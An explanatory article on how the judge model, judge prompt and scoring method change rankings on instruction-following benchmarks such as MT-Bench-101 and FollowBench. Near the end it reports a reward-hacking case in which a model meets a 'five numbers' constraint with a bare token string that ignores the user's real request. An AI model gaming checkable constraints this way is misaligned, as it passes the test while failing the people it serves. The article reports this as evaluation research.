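# How the choice of judge model and judge prompt changes instruction-following leaderboards

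## How judge verdicts become a ranking

An instruction-following benchmark tests whether a language model does what a user asks, in the form the user asks for. Its instructions include constraints, such as "answer in a table" or "use fewer than 100 words". A short program can check some of these by counting words or searching for a comma. Others need a reader, as when a letter must sound apologetic without admitting fault. Human readers are slow and expensive, so many benchmarks use another language model, called the judge. A leaderboard then ranks the models that wrote the answers, called the candidate models, by the judge's verdicts.

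A ranking built from judge verdicts depends on both the candidates and the grading. Changing the judge or rewriting its instructions may produce different scores for exactly the same answers. The scores can change without changing the order, which is usually what readers of a leaderboard care about.

The method took its present shape in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), which introduced MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions in eight categories, from writing to mathematics. In one question, the first turn asks for a travel blog post about Hawaii, and the second asks for a rewrite in which every sentence starts with the letter A. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored the candidate model's answer to each of the 160 turns out of 10, and the average was the candidate's MT-Bench score. To test whether GPT-4 could replace human graders, the team compared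 its verdicts with those of 58 expert-level humans. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with the humans in 85% of first-turn comparisons, and the humans agreed with one another in 81%.

### From an instruction to a rank

The organisers of a benchmark send each instruction to every candidate model and store the answers. An instruction might be "Recommend three museums in Vienna. Answer in a table, use at most 80 words, and address the reader formally." For each answer, the organisers assemble a judge prompt, which contains a description of the task, the instruction, the answer, a rubric (the part that explains what counts as a good or compliant answer) and the format in which the judge must reply. A program extracts the verdict from the judge's reply, averages each candidate's verdicts over all instructions, and sorts the candidates by their averages.

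Verdicts come in three kinds. In a checklist, the judge marks each constraint yes or no, so the museum answer would get three verdicts. A candidate's score is the share of constraints it passes. Some benchmarks, including SysBench, also have a score that credits an answer only if it meets all its constraints. In single-answer grading, the judge gives the whole answer a number, often from 1 to 10, as in MT-Bench. In pairwise comparison, the judge receives two answers to the same instruction and picks the better one or declares a tie, and the candidate's score is its win rate.

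If every candidate is compared with every other, the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of candidates, so benchmarks such as AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard compare each candidate with one fixed reference model instead. Judges may also favour an answer because of its position in the prompt, so organisers often run each comparison twice, with the order of the answers reversed. The advantage of pairwise comparison is that the judge has a second answer to compare with, whereas the meaning of a single score depends on how the judge interprets the scale. Zheng and colleagues warned that such scores would probably fluctuate more than pairwise results when the judge model changes.

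The same stored answers can be graded differently depending on the judge model, the scoring scale and the wording of the rubric. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (Ba, Mancenido and Pan, 2026) tests panels of judges by reversing the order of the answers and by replacing the standard rubric with a strict one or with one that demands evidence first. Organisers also decide whether to include worked examples or a reference answer, and whether the judge sees the constraints one at a time or all together. The software around the judge may matter too. *Thumb on the scale* (2026) distinguishes a bare call, which sends only the judge prompt, from an agent session, which wraps the same prompt in a further system prompt and a loop of tool use. Extracting the verdict from the judge's reply can also fail. In a pilot reported in *Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026), the program could not extract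 a verdict from about 24% of the replies of one judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, until Ayyagari forced the judge to answer in a fixed format.

In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) combined ten judge models, three prompt lengths and two levels of reasoning effort to make 60 judges. Each judge marked the same 600 answers to hard exam questions as correct or incorrect, with the reference answer in view. Accuracy varied little, from 92.7% for the worst judge to 98.3% for the best, but the mix of errors changed a great deal with prompt length. False passes (wrong answers marked correct) made up 81.3% of errors with the shortest prompt and 52.4% with the longest. Lower reasoning effort affected neither accuracy nor the mix of errors.

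A judge with the average accuracy of 96.5% makes about 21 errors in 600 answers, so switching from the shortest to the longest prompt changes the measured pass rate by roughly two points. That change is modest, but it would matter between candidates with close scores. All 600 answers came from a single candidate, Gemini 3.1 Pro, so there was no ranking for the prompt to affect.

### Why a shift in scores need not change the order

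Some algebra shows when a ranking survives its judge's mistakes. Suppose the judge gives yes/no verdicts on constraints, and let p be the true share of constraints that a candidate satisfies. The judge can go wrong by failing a constraint that the answer satisfies or by passing one that it violates. Let t be the chance that the judge passes a satisfied constraint, and f the chance that it passes a violated one. The passes then come from two places. Satisfied constraints contribute p·t, and violated constraints that slip through contribute (1 − p)·f. The measured pass rate m is their sum:

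m = p·t + (1 − p)·f

The formula comes from the study of imperfect medical tests, where it is used to estimate how many people are ill from how many tested positive. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language-model judges. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) notes that it also covers pairwise verdicts, where p is then the share of comparisons in which humans would prefer the candidate.

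The formula can be rearranged as m = f + p·(t − f). If t and f are the same for all candidates and t exceeds f, the measured score rises linearly with the true score, so the candidates are ranked correctly even if their scores are wrong. Requiring t to exceed f is a weak condition, which *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) describes as doing better than random guessing.

The judge's errors do change the level of the scores. The measured rate is too high when p is below f/(f + 1 − t) and too low when p is above it. In an example from Lee and colleagues, where t = 0.9 and f = 0.3, that threshold is 75%. The errors also shrink the measured gap between two candidates to (t − f) times the true gap.

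Suppose model A satisfies 80% of its constraints, model B satisfies 78%, and the judge passes 98% of satisfied constraints. If the judge also passes 10% of violated constraints for both models, A scores 80.4 and B scores 78.6. Both scores are slightly too high and the gap shrinks from 2.0 points to just under 1.8, but A still leads. If the judge instead passes 30% of B's violations and 10% of A's, B leads by 83.0 to 80.4.

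| Case | Model | True share p | t | f | Measured rate m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal error rates | A | 80% | 0.98 | 0.10 | 80.4% |
| Equal error rates | B | 78% | 0.98 | 0.10 | 78.6% |
| Judge easier on B | A | 80% | 0.98 | 0.10 | 80.4% |
| Judge easier on B | B | 78% | 0.98 | 0.30 | 83.0% |

B now leads by 83.0 to 80.4. This is a rank reversal, because the two candidates have changed places and only the grading is different. An f below 0.30 can also reverse the ranking, since B overtakes A once the judge passes more than 18% of B's violations.

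Differences in t affect the ranking even more than differences in f, because good candidates satisfy most of their constraints and t applies to all of those. With f back at 0.10 for both models, A loses its lead if the judge passes fewer than 95.8% of A's satisfied constraints while passing 98% of B's. This gap of 2.2 points in t has the same effect as a gap of 8 points in f.

High agreement with humans does little to prevent a wrong ranking. In the case where B wrongly wins, the judge's verdicts are correct on about 94% of all constraints across the two models. That is within the range of accuracies that Vaugrante and Hagendorff found on their exam questions, where judges with similar overall accuracy made very different kinds of error.

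If human graders label a sample of answers, the organisers can estimate t and f and adjust the scores by solving the formula for p, which gives p = (m − f)/(t − f). But using the same t and f for every candidate applies one straight line to all the scores, so it doesn't correct a wrong order. Undoing a reversal requires separate estimates for each candidate, and each candidate then needs a new set of human labels.

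Fiedler found a real case of such a reversal, in question answering rather than instruction following. On the biology questions of MMLU-Pro, a knowledge test with an answer key, Gemma 3 12B was actually 4.8 points better than Qwen 2.5 7B. It appeared 12.7 points worse with Mistral Large as the judge and 11.5 points worse with Gemma 4 31B. Correcting the scores with one shared pair of error rates widened these false gaps to 33.0 and 21.8 points, respectively. Both judges were poor at the task. For Mistral Large, t − f was 0.38 on Qwen's answers and only 0.09 on Gemma 3's, which is close to guessing. The case therefore proves that such reversals happen, but it is little evidence of how often they happen with a competent judge.

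### Why a judge may be easier on one candidate

One judge is more lenient than another if it gives higher scores or more passes to the same answers. (Vaugrante and Hagendorff use the word more narrowly, for the share of a judge's errors that are false passes.) Leniency is common. In *Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge* (2026), four of five judges were systematically more generous than a human expert. In *SLMJury* (2026), a study of small models as judges, the three best judges accepted a wrong answer in roughly 60–65% of their errors. Leniency can change the ranking only if it helps some candidates more than others, and there are at least three reasons to expect that it sometimes will.

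A judge may be more lenient toward a fluent failure, a well-written answer that breaks an instruction. Suppose two candidates both break the 80-word limit in the museum example by writing 95 words, one in a polished table and the other in a clumsy list. A judge whose verdict depends partly on general impression will pass the polished answer more often, although the violation is identical. A candidate whose failures are well written then has a higher f than one whose failures are clumsy. Adding more judges may not help much if they all favor the same style. Ba and colleagues list writing norms from the internet and shared stylistic tastes among the causes of several judges agreeing for the same wrong reason.

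A second possible bias is toward longer answers, which a judge may take for more thorough ones. This would favor candidates that habitually write at length. Studies from around 2023 treated this as a serious problem, but Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) found almost no sign of it in *Reliability without Validity*. They tested 21 judges on MT-Bench comparisons and correlated the difference in length between two answers with the judge's choice. The correlation was below 0.011 for every judge. However, they used a single pairwise prompt and warn against applying the result to other rubrics. A yes/no checklist is a different task, and a long answer also gives the judge more text in which to overlook a violation.

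The third reason is self-preference, a judge's tendency to favour answers from itself or from models of its own family. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) measured this directly with yes/no verdicts on IFEval, a benchmark of 541 prompts whose constraints a program can check, so the true verdict on each constraint was known. For each judge and each candidate, the paper reports how often the judge passed a constraint that the answer violated, which is f. It then divides a judge's f on its own answers by its average f on answers from unrelated models. This ratio separates self-preference from leniency, because a judge that is equally lenient with all models gets a ratio of 1.

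On IFEval, eleven of the twelve judges had self-preference ratios above 1, but the effect was statistically significant for only two. One of these was Qwen 3 235B, with a ratio of 1.30 (95% interval 1.11 to 1.48). GPT-5 had a higher ratio, 1.47, but its interval (0.48 to 2.53) was too wide to rule out no self-preference. The effect was much larger on programming tasks, where GPT-5's ratio was about 20. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark whose criteria call for opinion, self-preference skewed scores by up to 10 points. A majority vote among judges from five model families reduced the bias without removing it.

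If the judge belongs to B's family, it might pass B's violations 1.30 times as often as A's. When it passes 10% of A's violations and 13% of B's, A leads with a measured score of 80.4% to B's 79.3%. When it is more lenient and passes 30% of A's violations and 39% of B's, B leads by 85.0% to 84.4%. Leniency and self-preference are separate, but leniency increases the effect of a mild self-preference because the judge wrongly passes more responses. A benchmark that combines a forgiving rubric with a judge related to some of the candidates therefore deserves more suspicion than either fact alone would suggest.

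### Counting reversals with Kendall's tau

Ten candidates form 45 pairs, so a summary number helps when comparing two rankings of them. Kendall's tau is the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs (assuming no ties).

Suppose one judge ranks three models A, B, C and a second judge ranks them B, A, C. Of the three pairs, the judges agree on two (A beats C and B beats C) and disagree on one (A and B), so Kendall's tau is (2 − 1)/3, or about 0.33. Identical rankings give 1 and exactly opposite rankings give −1. With only three models, a single swap between neighbours lowers tau from 1 to 0.33, so a low tau on a short leaderboard can reflect a small disagreement.

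The share of pairs in opposite order is (1 − tau)/2, which is often easier to grasp than tau itself. When Ayyagari ranked ten candidates on Arena-Hard, the rankings by Gemini 2.5 Pro and by two Claude Sonnet judges had taus between 0.42 and 0.64. That means 18% to 29% of the pairs stood in opposite order, or about 8 to 13 pairs out of 45. (A cap on answer length had cut off some of the candidates' answers, and the values are sensitive to that.)

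Tau does not depend on where in the ranking a swap occurs. If the second judge had ranked the three models A, C, B, tau would again be 0.33, even though the winner would not have changed. A reader who wants to know which model is best therefore needs to see the top of both rankings as well as tau.

### Noise in the old judge

If two candidates change places after an organiser replaces the judge, the new judge is not necessarily the cause. The old judge might also have swapped them if it had been run again with the same prompt on the same answers. The share of verdicts that change in such a rerun is the test-retest disagreement, and *Thumb on the scale* calls the corresponding count of changed outcomes the noise floor. Replacing the judge has a demonstrated effect only if it changes more results than rerunning the old judge does.

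Some noise remains even after fixing the model version and setting the temperature to zero, which should make the model always choose its most probable next word. Ayyagari did both and still saw between 0.13% and 9.7% of verdicts change, depending on the judge.

Random changes in verdicts between runs affect the ranking less when there are more verdicts, because changes in opposite directions largely cancel. If 3% of verdicts flip between two runs, independently and equally often each way, the measured gap between A and B would typically move by about 0.8 points with 1,000 constraints per candidate, and A's lead of 1.8 points would usually survive. With 200 constraints, the gap would move by about 1.7 points, and a reversal would not be very surprising. Ayyagari's results fit this pattern. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as judge, the set of top models stayed the same over ten runs at every cutoff examined,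 though some neighbours in the middle of the ranking swapped places. With the noisier Claude Sonnet judges, the membership of each judge's top three or top five changed in roughly half of the comparisons between runs.

However, a judge with low test-retest disagreement can still judge badly. Norman and colleagues found that the small model Qwen 3 8B had almost perfect test-retest reliability (0.992), yet its choices between two answers departed from an even split by 19 points depending on which answer came first. Rerunning a judge reveals its random errors but not its systematic ones, including any unequal f.

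A fair comparison of two judges needs at least two runs of each on the same stored answers. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) uses this approach to test changes to the judge's instructions on Arena-Hard. It holds the prompts and answers fixed and repeats runs to measure how much each setup's verdicts vary between runs. The runs should also be close together in time, because a provider can change a hosted model without notice, and a rerun months later may reflect that change as well as noise.

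## MT-Bench-101: a second judge on the top five models

Bai, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *MT-Bench-101*, ranked 21 models on multi-turn conversation with GPT-4 as the judge, then regraded the top five with the open model Qwen-72B-Chat. They concluded that the two judges' rankings were consistent. That is true of the overall averages, but on most individual tasks the judges put the five models in different orders.

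### From turns to a dialogue score

MT-Bench-101 contains 1,388 dialogues with 4,208 turns, many times more than the original MT-Bench. GPT-4 wrote the dialogues, and the benchmark includes only those that all five human annotators considered high quality. The dialogues cover 13 tasks, some of which test instruction following directly. In format rephrasing, for example, the user asks the model to rewrite its last answer in another format, such as a list. In separate input, the first turn gives an instruction and later turns supply the material it applies to. Other tasks test memory, mathematical reasoning, or whether the model stands by a correct answer when the user wrongly disputes it.

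At each turn, the candidate model receives the earlier dialogue from the dataset, including good answers to previous turns, and writes only the next reply. All candidates therefore answer from the same history, and a candidate's early mistakes cannot affect its later replies.

The judge must explain its reasons before scoring each reply from 1 to 10. It follows guidelines for the task that describe four score bands (1–3, 4–6, 7–9 and 10). In one separate-input dialogue, the user asked for a synonym of "the following word" without giving a word. The candidate picked "happy" itself and answered "joyful". GPT-4 gave this reply a 1 because the candidate should have asked for the word.

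A dialogue's score is its lowest turn score, so a dialogue with turn scores of 9, 9 and 2 gets a 2, where averaging would give it 6.7. Bai and colleagues chose this rule because one failed reply can spoil a whole conversation and because the good answers in the history make later turns easier. They tested the second point on two tasks with a small model, ChatGLM3-6B. Its scores rose from turn to turn when the history contained the dataset's answers and gradually fell when the history contained the model's own answers. Under the lowest-turn rule, a candidate cannot make up for a failed first turn by copying the pattern of good answers afterwards.

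The rule also makes a dialogue's score more sensitive to harsh mistakes by the judge. If the judge wrongly gives a low score to 5% of good replies, about 14% of dialogues with three good replies end up with a low score. An average would dilute each of these mistakes. (In two tasks, self-correction and self-affirmation, the judge grades only one reply per dialogue, so the rule makes no difference.)

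Scoring models by their lowest scores instead of their averages can lower results sharply. *UniDial-EvalKit* (2026), which presents a toolkit for running several conversation benchmarks under common settings, compared the two methods on Multi-IF, a benchmark of multi-turn instructions. Taking the lowest score both within and across turns, instead of the average, reduced Qwen3-Max's score from 81.73% to 47.50% and GLM-5's from 52.63% to 7.13%. The models' ranking stayed mostly the same.

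Bai and colleagues set the temperature of both judges to 0.6, so a rerun could change some scores. The published tables contain one score per model and task for each judge, with no measure of how much scores vary between runs.

### The same overall order, with smaller gaps

The table gives the five models' overall scores, which are plain averages over the 13 tasks, and their scores in mathematical reasoning.

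| Candidate model | Overall, GPT-4 as judge | Overall, Qwen as judge | Maths, GPT-4 as judge | Maths, Qwen as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 8.86 | 8.75 | 7.15 | 8.25 |
| Yi-34B | 8.10 | 8.60 | 4.07 | 7.77 |
| GPT-3.5 | 7.99 | 8.49 | 4.48 | 7.34 |
| Qwen-14B | 7.82 | 8.40 | 3.50 | 7.47 |
| Mixtral | 7.38 | 8.32 | 4.19 | 7.10 |

The two judges rank the five models in the same overall order, but the gap between first and last is 1.48 points with GPT-4 as judge and 0.43 with Qwen-72B-Chat. Qwen-72B-Chat scored Mixtral 0.94 points higher than GPT-4 did but scored GPT-4 0.11 points lower, so leniency alone does not explain the smaller gap. Qwen-72B-Chat used much less of the scale. Across all 13 tasks, the averages it gave the five models range from 7.10 to 9.20, while the averages GPT-4 gave range from 3.50 to 9.98.

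GPT-4 and Qwen-72B-Chat ranked the five models in the same order, which is evidence that the two judges respond to some of the same differences between models. Two unrelated rankings of five models would match only once in 120 times. But Qwen-72B-Chat covered only 10 of the 210 possible pairs among the 21 models. GPT-4's ranking also determined which five models Qwen-72B-Chat graded, so the check could not show whether Qwen-72B-Chat would have put a lower-ranked model in the top five.

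A reversal would be easiest in the untested part of the ranking. With GPT-4 as judge, the nine models from sixth to fourteenth place all score between 6.85 and 7.15. If Qwen-72B-Chat compressed their scores as much as it did those of the top five, all nine would lie within about 0.09 points of one another. A small difference in how the two judges score individual models could then reorder them.

### Reversals in mathematical reasoning

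In mathematical reasoning, the two judges agree that GPT-4 is the best of the five and on little else. With GPT-4 as judge, the order is GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Mixtral, Yi-34B, Qwen-14B. With Qwen-72B-Chat, it is GPT-4, Yi-34B, Qwen-14B, GPT-3.5, Mixtral. Four of the ten pairs change order:

- Yi-34B and GPT-3.5
- Yi-34B and Mixtral
- GPT-3.5 and Qwen-14B
- Qwen-14B and Mixtral

Kendall's tau is therefore (6 − 4)/10, or 0.2. Bai and colleagues do not compute tau, so this figure and the counts of reversals below are calculated from their published scores. GPT-4's clear lead accounts for four of the six pairs that keep their order. Among the other four models, two pairs keep their order and four reverse, so tau is −0.33.

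Some of these reversals may be noise. If rerunning a judge typically changed each dialogue's score by about 1 point at random, the gap between two models' averages over the task's 108 dialogues would typically move by 0.14 points. Two of the reversals depend on gaps of about that size. GPT-4 as judge put Mixtral only 0.12 ahead of Yi-34B, and Qwen-72B-Chat as judge put Qwen-14B only 0.13 ahead of GPT-3.5. If reruns undid both reversals, tau would rise to 0.6. The other two reversals have gaps of at least 0.37 points under each judge, so noise of this size would rarely produce them.

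Bai and colleagues do not state whether the second judge graded the same stored answers as the first or whether the candidate models answered again. If they answered again, the new answers could be another source of variation.

Qwen-72B-Chat also probably accepted many solutions that GPT-4 considered wrong, so the judges seem to differ in more than how they use the scale. The guidelines for this task tell the judge to check each answer against a reference solution, and they reserve 7–9 for correct answers with most of the necessary steps and 4–6 for partly correct ones. The four models below GPT-4 average between 3.50 and 4.48 with GPT-4 as judge and between 7.10 and 7.77 with Qwen-72B-Chat. The published scores don't show which judge was right, but someone could check the solutions by hand.

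In general reasoning, which covers puzzles and logical deduction, four of the ten pairs also reverse, and tau is again 0.2. When Qwen-72B-Chat replaces GPT-4 as judge, Yi-34B climbs from fourth to second in mathematics but drops from second to last in general reasoning. Over all 13 tasks, 28 of the 130 pairs (22%) reverse, and another three are tied under Qwen-72B-Chat. The two judges rank all five models in the same order on only two tasks: self-affirmation, where the model must defend a correct answer, and proactive interaction, where it must keep the conversation going with a question or comment.

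The overall order stays the same because the changes partly cancel in the average. With GPT-4 as judge, GPT-3.5 beats Yi-34B in eight of the 13 tasks, but Yi-34B still finishes ahead overall, mainly because of large leads in self-affirmation and in working out what a pronoun refers to. With Qwen-72B-Chat as judge, Yi-34B wins nine tasks. Both judges' scores put Yi-34B slightly ahead overall, but they favor different models in six of the tasks. The second judge's results offer some reassurance to a reader who only wants the overall ranking of these five models, but not to one choosing a model for mathematics.

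### What five models show about self-preference

Bai and colleagues added the second judge because GPT-4 might favour its own answers, and they concluded that this problem was minor in their benchmark. GPT-4 still ranks first when the judge is Qwen-72B-Chat, a model from another family. This is good evidence that its first place does not depend on self-preference. The size of its lead is less certain, because its margin over Yi-34B falls from 0.76 points to 0.15. If the margin had shrunk in the same proportion as the gap between first and last place, it would have been 0.22. The further drop of 0.07 could come from GPT-4 favouring itself, from Qwen-72B-Chat being poor at telling good answers apart, or from noise, and five averages are too few to separate these explanations.

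Qwen-72B-Chat was not a candidate, so we cannot tell from its scores whether it favours its own answers. Qwen-14B, a smaller model from the same family, was a candidate, and there is little sign that Qwen-72B-Chat favoured it. Qwen-14B ranks fourth overall under both judges. When Qwen-72B-Chat replaces GPT-4 as judge, Qwen-14B ranks lower in eight tasks, the same in three and higher in two.

The two exceptions are the reasoning tasks. In mathematics, Qwen-14B rises from last to third, overtaking GPT-3.5 and Mixtral, as family preference would predict. But Yi-34B, which comes from a different developer, also climbs two places. A judge that scores certain ways of writing out a solution more highly, or misses certain errors, could produce the same pattern regardless of family.

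Bai and colleagues had no independent check on the answers like the one Pombal and colleagues used on IFEval. Even without such a check, it helps to have more models serve as both judge and candidate. *CyclicJudge* (2026) uses the same five models in both roles on the original MT-Bench, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Readers can then compare the score each model gives itself with the scores it gets from the other four, and adjust for each judge's general leniency. Bai and colleagues had only two judges, one of which did not grade itself.

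### Agreement with five human experts

Bai and colleagues also tested their grading method against people. Five expert annotators rated 100 randomly chosen dialogues from 1 to 10. GPT-4's ratings agreed with the experts' in 87% of cases, while the experts agreed with one another in 80%. Removing the scoring guidelines lowered GPT-4's agreement with the experts to 77%, and separately, using each dialogue's average turn score instead of its lowest lowered it to 75%.

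The first result shows that a rubric's wording can matter about as much as how turn scores are combined. The second supports the lowest-turn rule, since the annotators seem to have marked down a whole dialogue for one bad reply. With only 100 dialogues, a figure such as 87% has a margin of error of roughly 7 points, so the drops of 10 and 12 points are more convincing than GPT-4's 7-point advantage over the humans. That advantage almost disappears under Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect. GPT-4's average kappa with the individual annotators was 0.681, and the annotators' kappa among themselves was 0.672.

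These figures measure agreement on individual dialogues, not the order of the models. Bai and colleagues did not publish a ranking without the guidelines or with averaged turns, so the experiment doesn't show whether either change would reorder the models. The 100 dialogues would be too few to test this anyway, because even if they were spread evenly over the 21 models, each model would have fewer than five.

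The human ratings do not show which judge is better on mathematics either. A random sample of 100 dialogues would include about eight on mathematics, and the team reported human agreement only for GPT-4, at 87%. They still recommend Qwen-72B-Chat as a good alternative judge, partly because it is free and nobody can update or withdraw it. This helps anyone who wants to repeat a measurement years later, but it does not make the model's verdicts more accurate, and GPT-4's agreement rate does not show how often Qwen-72B-Chat agrees with humans.

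### Reruns in 2025 and 2026

Later users of the suite have published new scores without repeating the two-judge comparison. When the InternLM team released InternLM3-8B in January 2025, they ran MT-Bench-101 through OpenCompass, an open-source evaluation tool. They reported 8.87 for GPT-4o-mini, 8.59 for InternLM3-8B, 8.49 for Qwen2.5-7B and 8.37 for Llama3.1-8B. The results table does not name the judge and refers readers to OpenCompass's configuration files for the settings.

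Scores from different runs are comparable only if the judge and its prompt are the same. Replacing GPT-4 with Qwen-72B-Chat as the judge changed Mixtral's score by almost one point, so GPT-4o-mini's 8.87 doesn't by itself show that it performs as well as GPT-4, which received 8.86 in the original paper.

The 2026 rerun in *UniDial-EvalKit* names GPT-4.1 as its judge and keeps the original judge prompts and the lowest-turn rule. Its nine candidate models scored between 85.47% and 93.62% after conversion to a common percentage scale. The paper describes the benchmark as largely saturated, meaning that most current models score too close to the top for it to separate them. The paper also measures how well each of seven benchmarks distinguishes strong models, and counts anything below 0.2 as minimal. MT-Bench-101 got 0.03, the lowest of the seven.

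With GPT-4.1 as the only judge, the top four models were Qwen3-Max (93.62%), Qwen-3.6-27B (93.43%), GPT-5.4 (93.23%) and Gemma-4-31B (92.62%). The judge, an OpenAI model, scored both Qwen models above OpenAI's GPT-5.4, but by less than half a point. The 95% intervals of all four models overlap, so their order is uncertain even with the judge fixed. These intervals come from resampling the dialogues and do not account for how scores might change with a different judge.

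## FollowBench: three judge prompts compared with human graders

*FollowBench* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) gave one judge model three different prompts and compared its verdicts with those of human experts. Agreement ranged from 67% to 88% depending on the prompt. That is a large effect on individual verdicts, but the test covered only 100 answers and did not produce a ranking for each prompt.

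### Adding one constraint at a time

FollowBench contains 820 instructions from more than 50 language tasks, arranged in 164 groups. Each group starts with a simple request and adds one constraint per level, up to level 5. For example, a request for five films becomes one for five Chinese films at level 1 and five Chinese films released before 1990 at level 2. Other groups add background (the user works from home, then also has a small child), style (write like Shakespeare, then with some humour) or format (answer in a table, then with at most 20 words per explanation). In the example category, the prompt contains five worked examples in increasingly mixed formats, and the model must copy the format that goes with its question. A final category mixes several types of constraint.

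Programs grade the answers that can be checked automatically, such as extracted names, solutions to maths problems and everything in the example category. Nearly half of the instructions are open-ended, including all 150 on style, and Jiang and colleagues used GPT-4-Preview-1106, a version of GPT-4 from November 2023, to judge the answers to these. Replacing the judge could therefore change the whole style ranking but not the example ranking.

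GPT-4-Preview-1106 was also one of the 13 candidate models, and it came first. Self-preference probably does not explain its rank, because GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 were furthest ahead of the open models in the content, situation, example and mixed categories, where programs graded at least half of the answers. In the style category, where GPT-4 graded every answer, LLaMA2-Chat-70B was also among the top models.

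### What the judge sees

For an answer at level 3, the judge prompt contains the initial request, the level 1, 2 and 3 versions of the instruction, and the candidate's answer. It tells the judge to identify the three added constraints, decide whether the answer satisfies each one, and finish with a list of three YES or NO verdicts. The judge does not give an overall score.

The earlier versions help the judge work out what to check. In the working-from-home example, a judge that sees only the final instruction might treat the small child as background and not check whether the advice accounts for the child. In the film example, the number five is part of the initial request and doesn't count as an added constraint, which is hard to tell from the final wording. A judge that divides the instruction into constraints differently from the benchmark's designers can return a wrong list even if it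 interprets the answer correctly.

### Agreement with three experts

To test the prompt, the team randomly drew 100 cases that needed a judge, covering five types of constraint, all five levels and four candidate models. Three expert labellers decided whether each answer satisfied all its constraints, and their majority vote was the human verdict. The table shows how often GPT-4 agreed with that verdict. The margins are approximate 95% sampling errors, calculated from the published percentages.

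| Judge prompt | Earlier versions shown | Verdict | Agreement | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full prompt | Yes | YES or NO per constraint | 88% | ±6 points |
| Same prompt, earlier versions hidden | No | YES or NO per constraint | 79% | ±8 points |
| General quality | No | 0 to 10, with a pass above 5 | 67% | ±9 points |

Hiding the earlier versions lowered agreement by 9 points. Because the judge graded the same cases with both prompts, the strength of this result depends on how often the two sets of verdicts differed, which Jiang and colleagues do not report. If the judge was right with the full prompt and wrong with the shortened one in nine cases, and the reverse never happened, a result this one-sided would occur by chance about once in 250 times. If the full prompt was better in 21 cases and worse in 12, a gap this large would occur by chance about one time in six. The 21-point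 gap between the full prompt and the general quality prompt is unlikely to be due to chance in either case.

Jiang and colleagues emphasise that GPT-4's 88% agreement with the experts is higher than the experts' 85% agreement with one another. The two figures measure different things, because GPT-4 was compared with the experts' majority vote, which is steadier than any one expert's verdicts. If 85% is the average agreement between pairs of experts, all three agreed on about 78% of cases, and a typical expert matched the majority on about 92% or 93%. That last figure is somewhat inflated because each expert's own vote counts towards the majority, but the experiment is still only weak evidence that GPT-4 grades better than an individual expert.

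The labellers also judged whole answers, while the judge prompt calls for a verdict on each constraint. If an answer breaks only its second constraint and the judge marks only the third as broken, the judge and the labellers still agree that the answer fails. The 88% agreement therefore directly supports scores that require every constraint to be met, but only indirectly supports scores that count constraints one by one.

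### A different question on a different scale

The general quality prompt came from the developers of Vicuna, an open model, and asks the judge to score the response as a whole. Jiang and colleagues attribute its 67% agreement to the difference between following instructions and giving a good response. But the prompt changes the scale as well as the question, and the cutoff at 5 is arbitrary. If GPT-4 often gives a 6 or 7 to a good answer that breaks one constraint, a cutoff at 8 might have agreed better with the humans. The experiment cannot say how much of the drop comes from the question and how much from the scale. Separating them would take a yes/no question about quality, or a score from 0 to 10 for compliance. (Later sections cover experiments that change the rubric on a fixed scale, and others that change the scale.)

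There is other evidence that the question a judge is asked matters. In *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026) tested recent models on IFBench, whose constraints a program can check. They also had three judges rate from 1 to 10 how well each answer dealt with the underlying request. When told to include exactly five numbers, DeepSeek V4 Pro replied with only "No. 0 1 2 3 4,". That satisfied the constraint but got 2.00 for quality, while the model's answer to the same request without the constraint got 9.33. Models that satisfied more constraints tended to get lower quality ratings, so ranking models by constraints satisfied would tend to produce a different order from ranking them by quality.

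Jiang and colleagues did not recompute the leaderboard with either of the weaker prompts, and 100 answers from four models are too few to show whether the extra mistakes would reorder it. They acknowledge that their method relies on prompt engineering and that a better prompt might change the reported scores.

### Three scores from the same verdicts

FollowBench converts the yes/no verdicts into three scores:

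- The hard satisfaction rate is the share of instructions for which the answer satisfies every constraint.
- The soft satisfaction rate is the share of individual constraints that the answers satisfy.
- Consistent satisfaction levels are the number of levels in a row, starting from level 1, at which the candidate satisfies everything. The score is an average over all groups and runs from 0 to 5.

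(Papers on FollowBench shorten the soft satisfaction rate to SSR, an abbreviation that SysBench uses for something else.)

In symbols, let sᵢⱼ be 1 if the answer to instruction i satisfies constraint j, and 0 if it does not. For m instructions with n constraints each:

hard satisfaction rate = (1/m) · Σᵢ (sᵢ₁ · sᵢ₂ · … · sᵢₙ)

soft satisfaction rate = (1/(m·n)) · Σᵢ Σⱼ sᵢⱼ

The overall rates are averages over the five levels. If a candidate satisfies everything in one group except one constraint at level 3, its hard satisfaction rate for the group is 80% and its soft satisfaction rate is 93%. It has two consistent satisfaction levels, because the count stops at the first failure.

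The metric alone can reverse the order of two models, with the same judge, prompt and verdicts:

| Candidate model | Hard satisfaction rate | Soft satisfaction rate | Consistent satisfaction levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| WizardLM-13B | 52.5% | 60.7% | 2.2 |
| Vicuna-13B | 51.1% | 60.8% | 2.1 |
| LLaMA2-Chat-13B | 49.2% | 56.4% | 2.2 |
| Qwen-Chat-14B | 47.3% | 57.3% | 1.9 |

WizardLM-13B has a higher hard rate than Vicuna-13B overall, but a lower soft rate. Level 1 has only one constraint, so the two rates are identical there, and Vicuna leads by 2.4 points. At every later level WizardLM has the higher hard rate, by up to 3.9 points, but its advantage on the soft rate is smaller and disappears at level 4. Vicuna's failures are spread over more answers, which lowers its hard rate.

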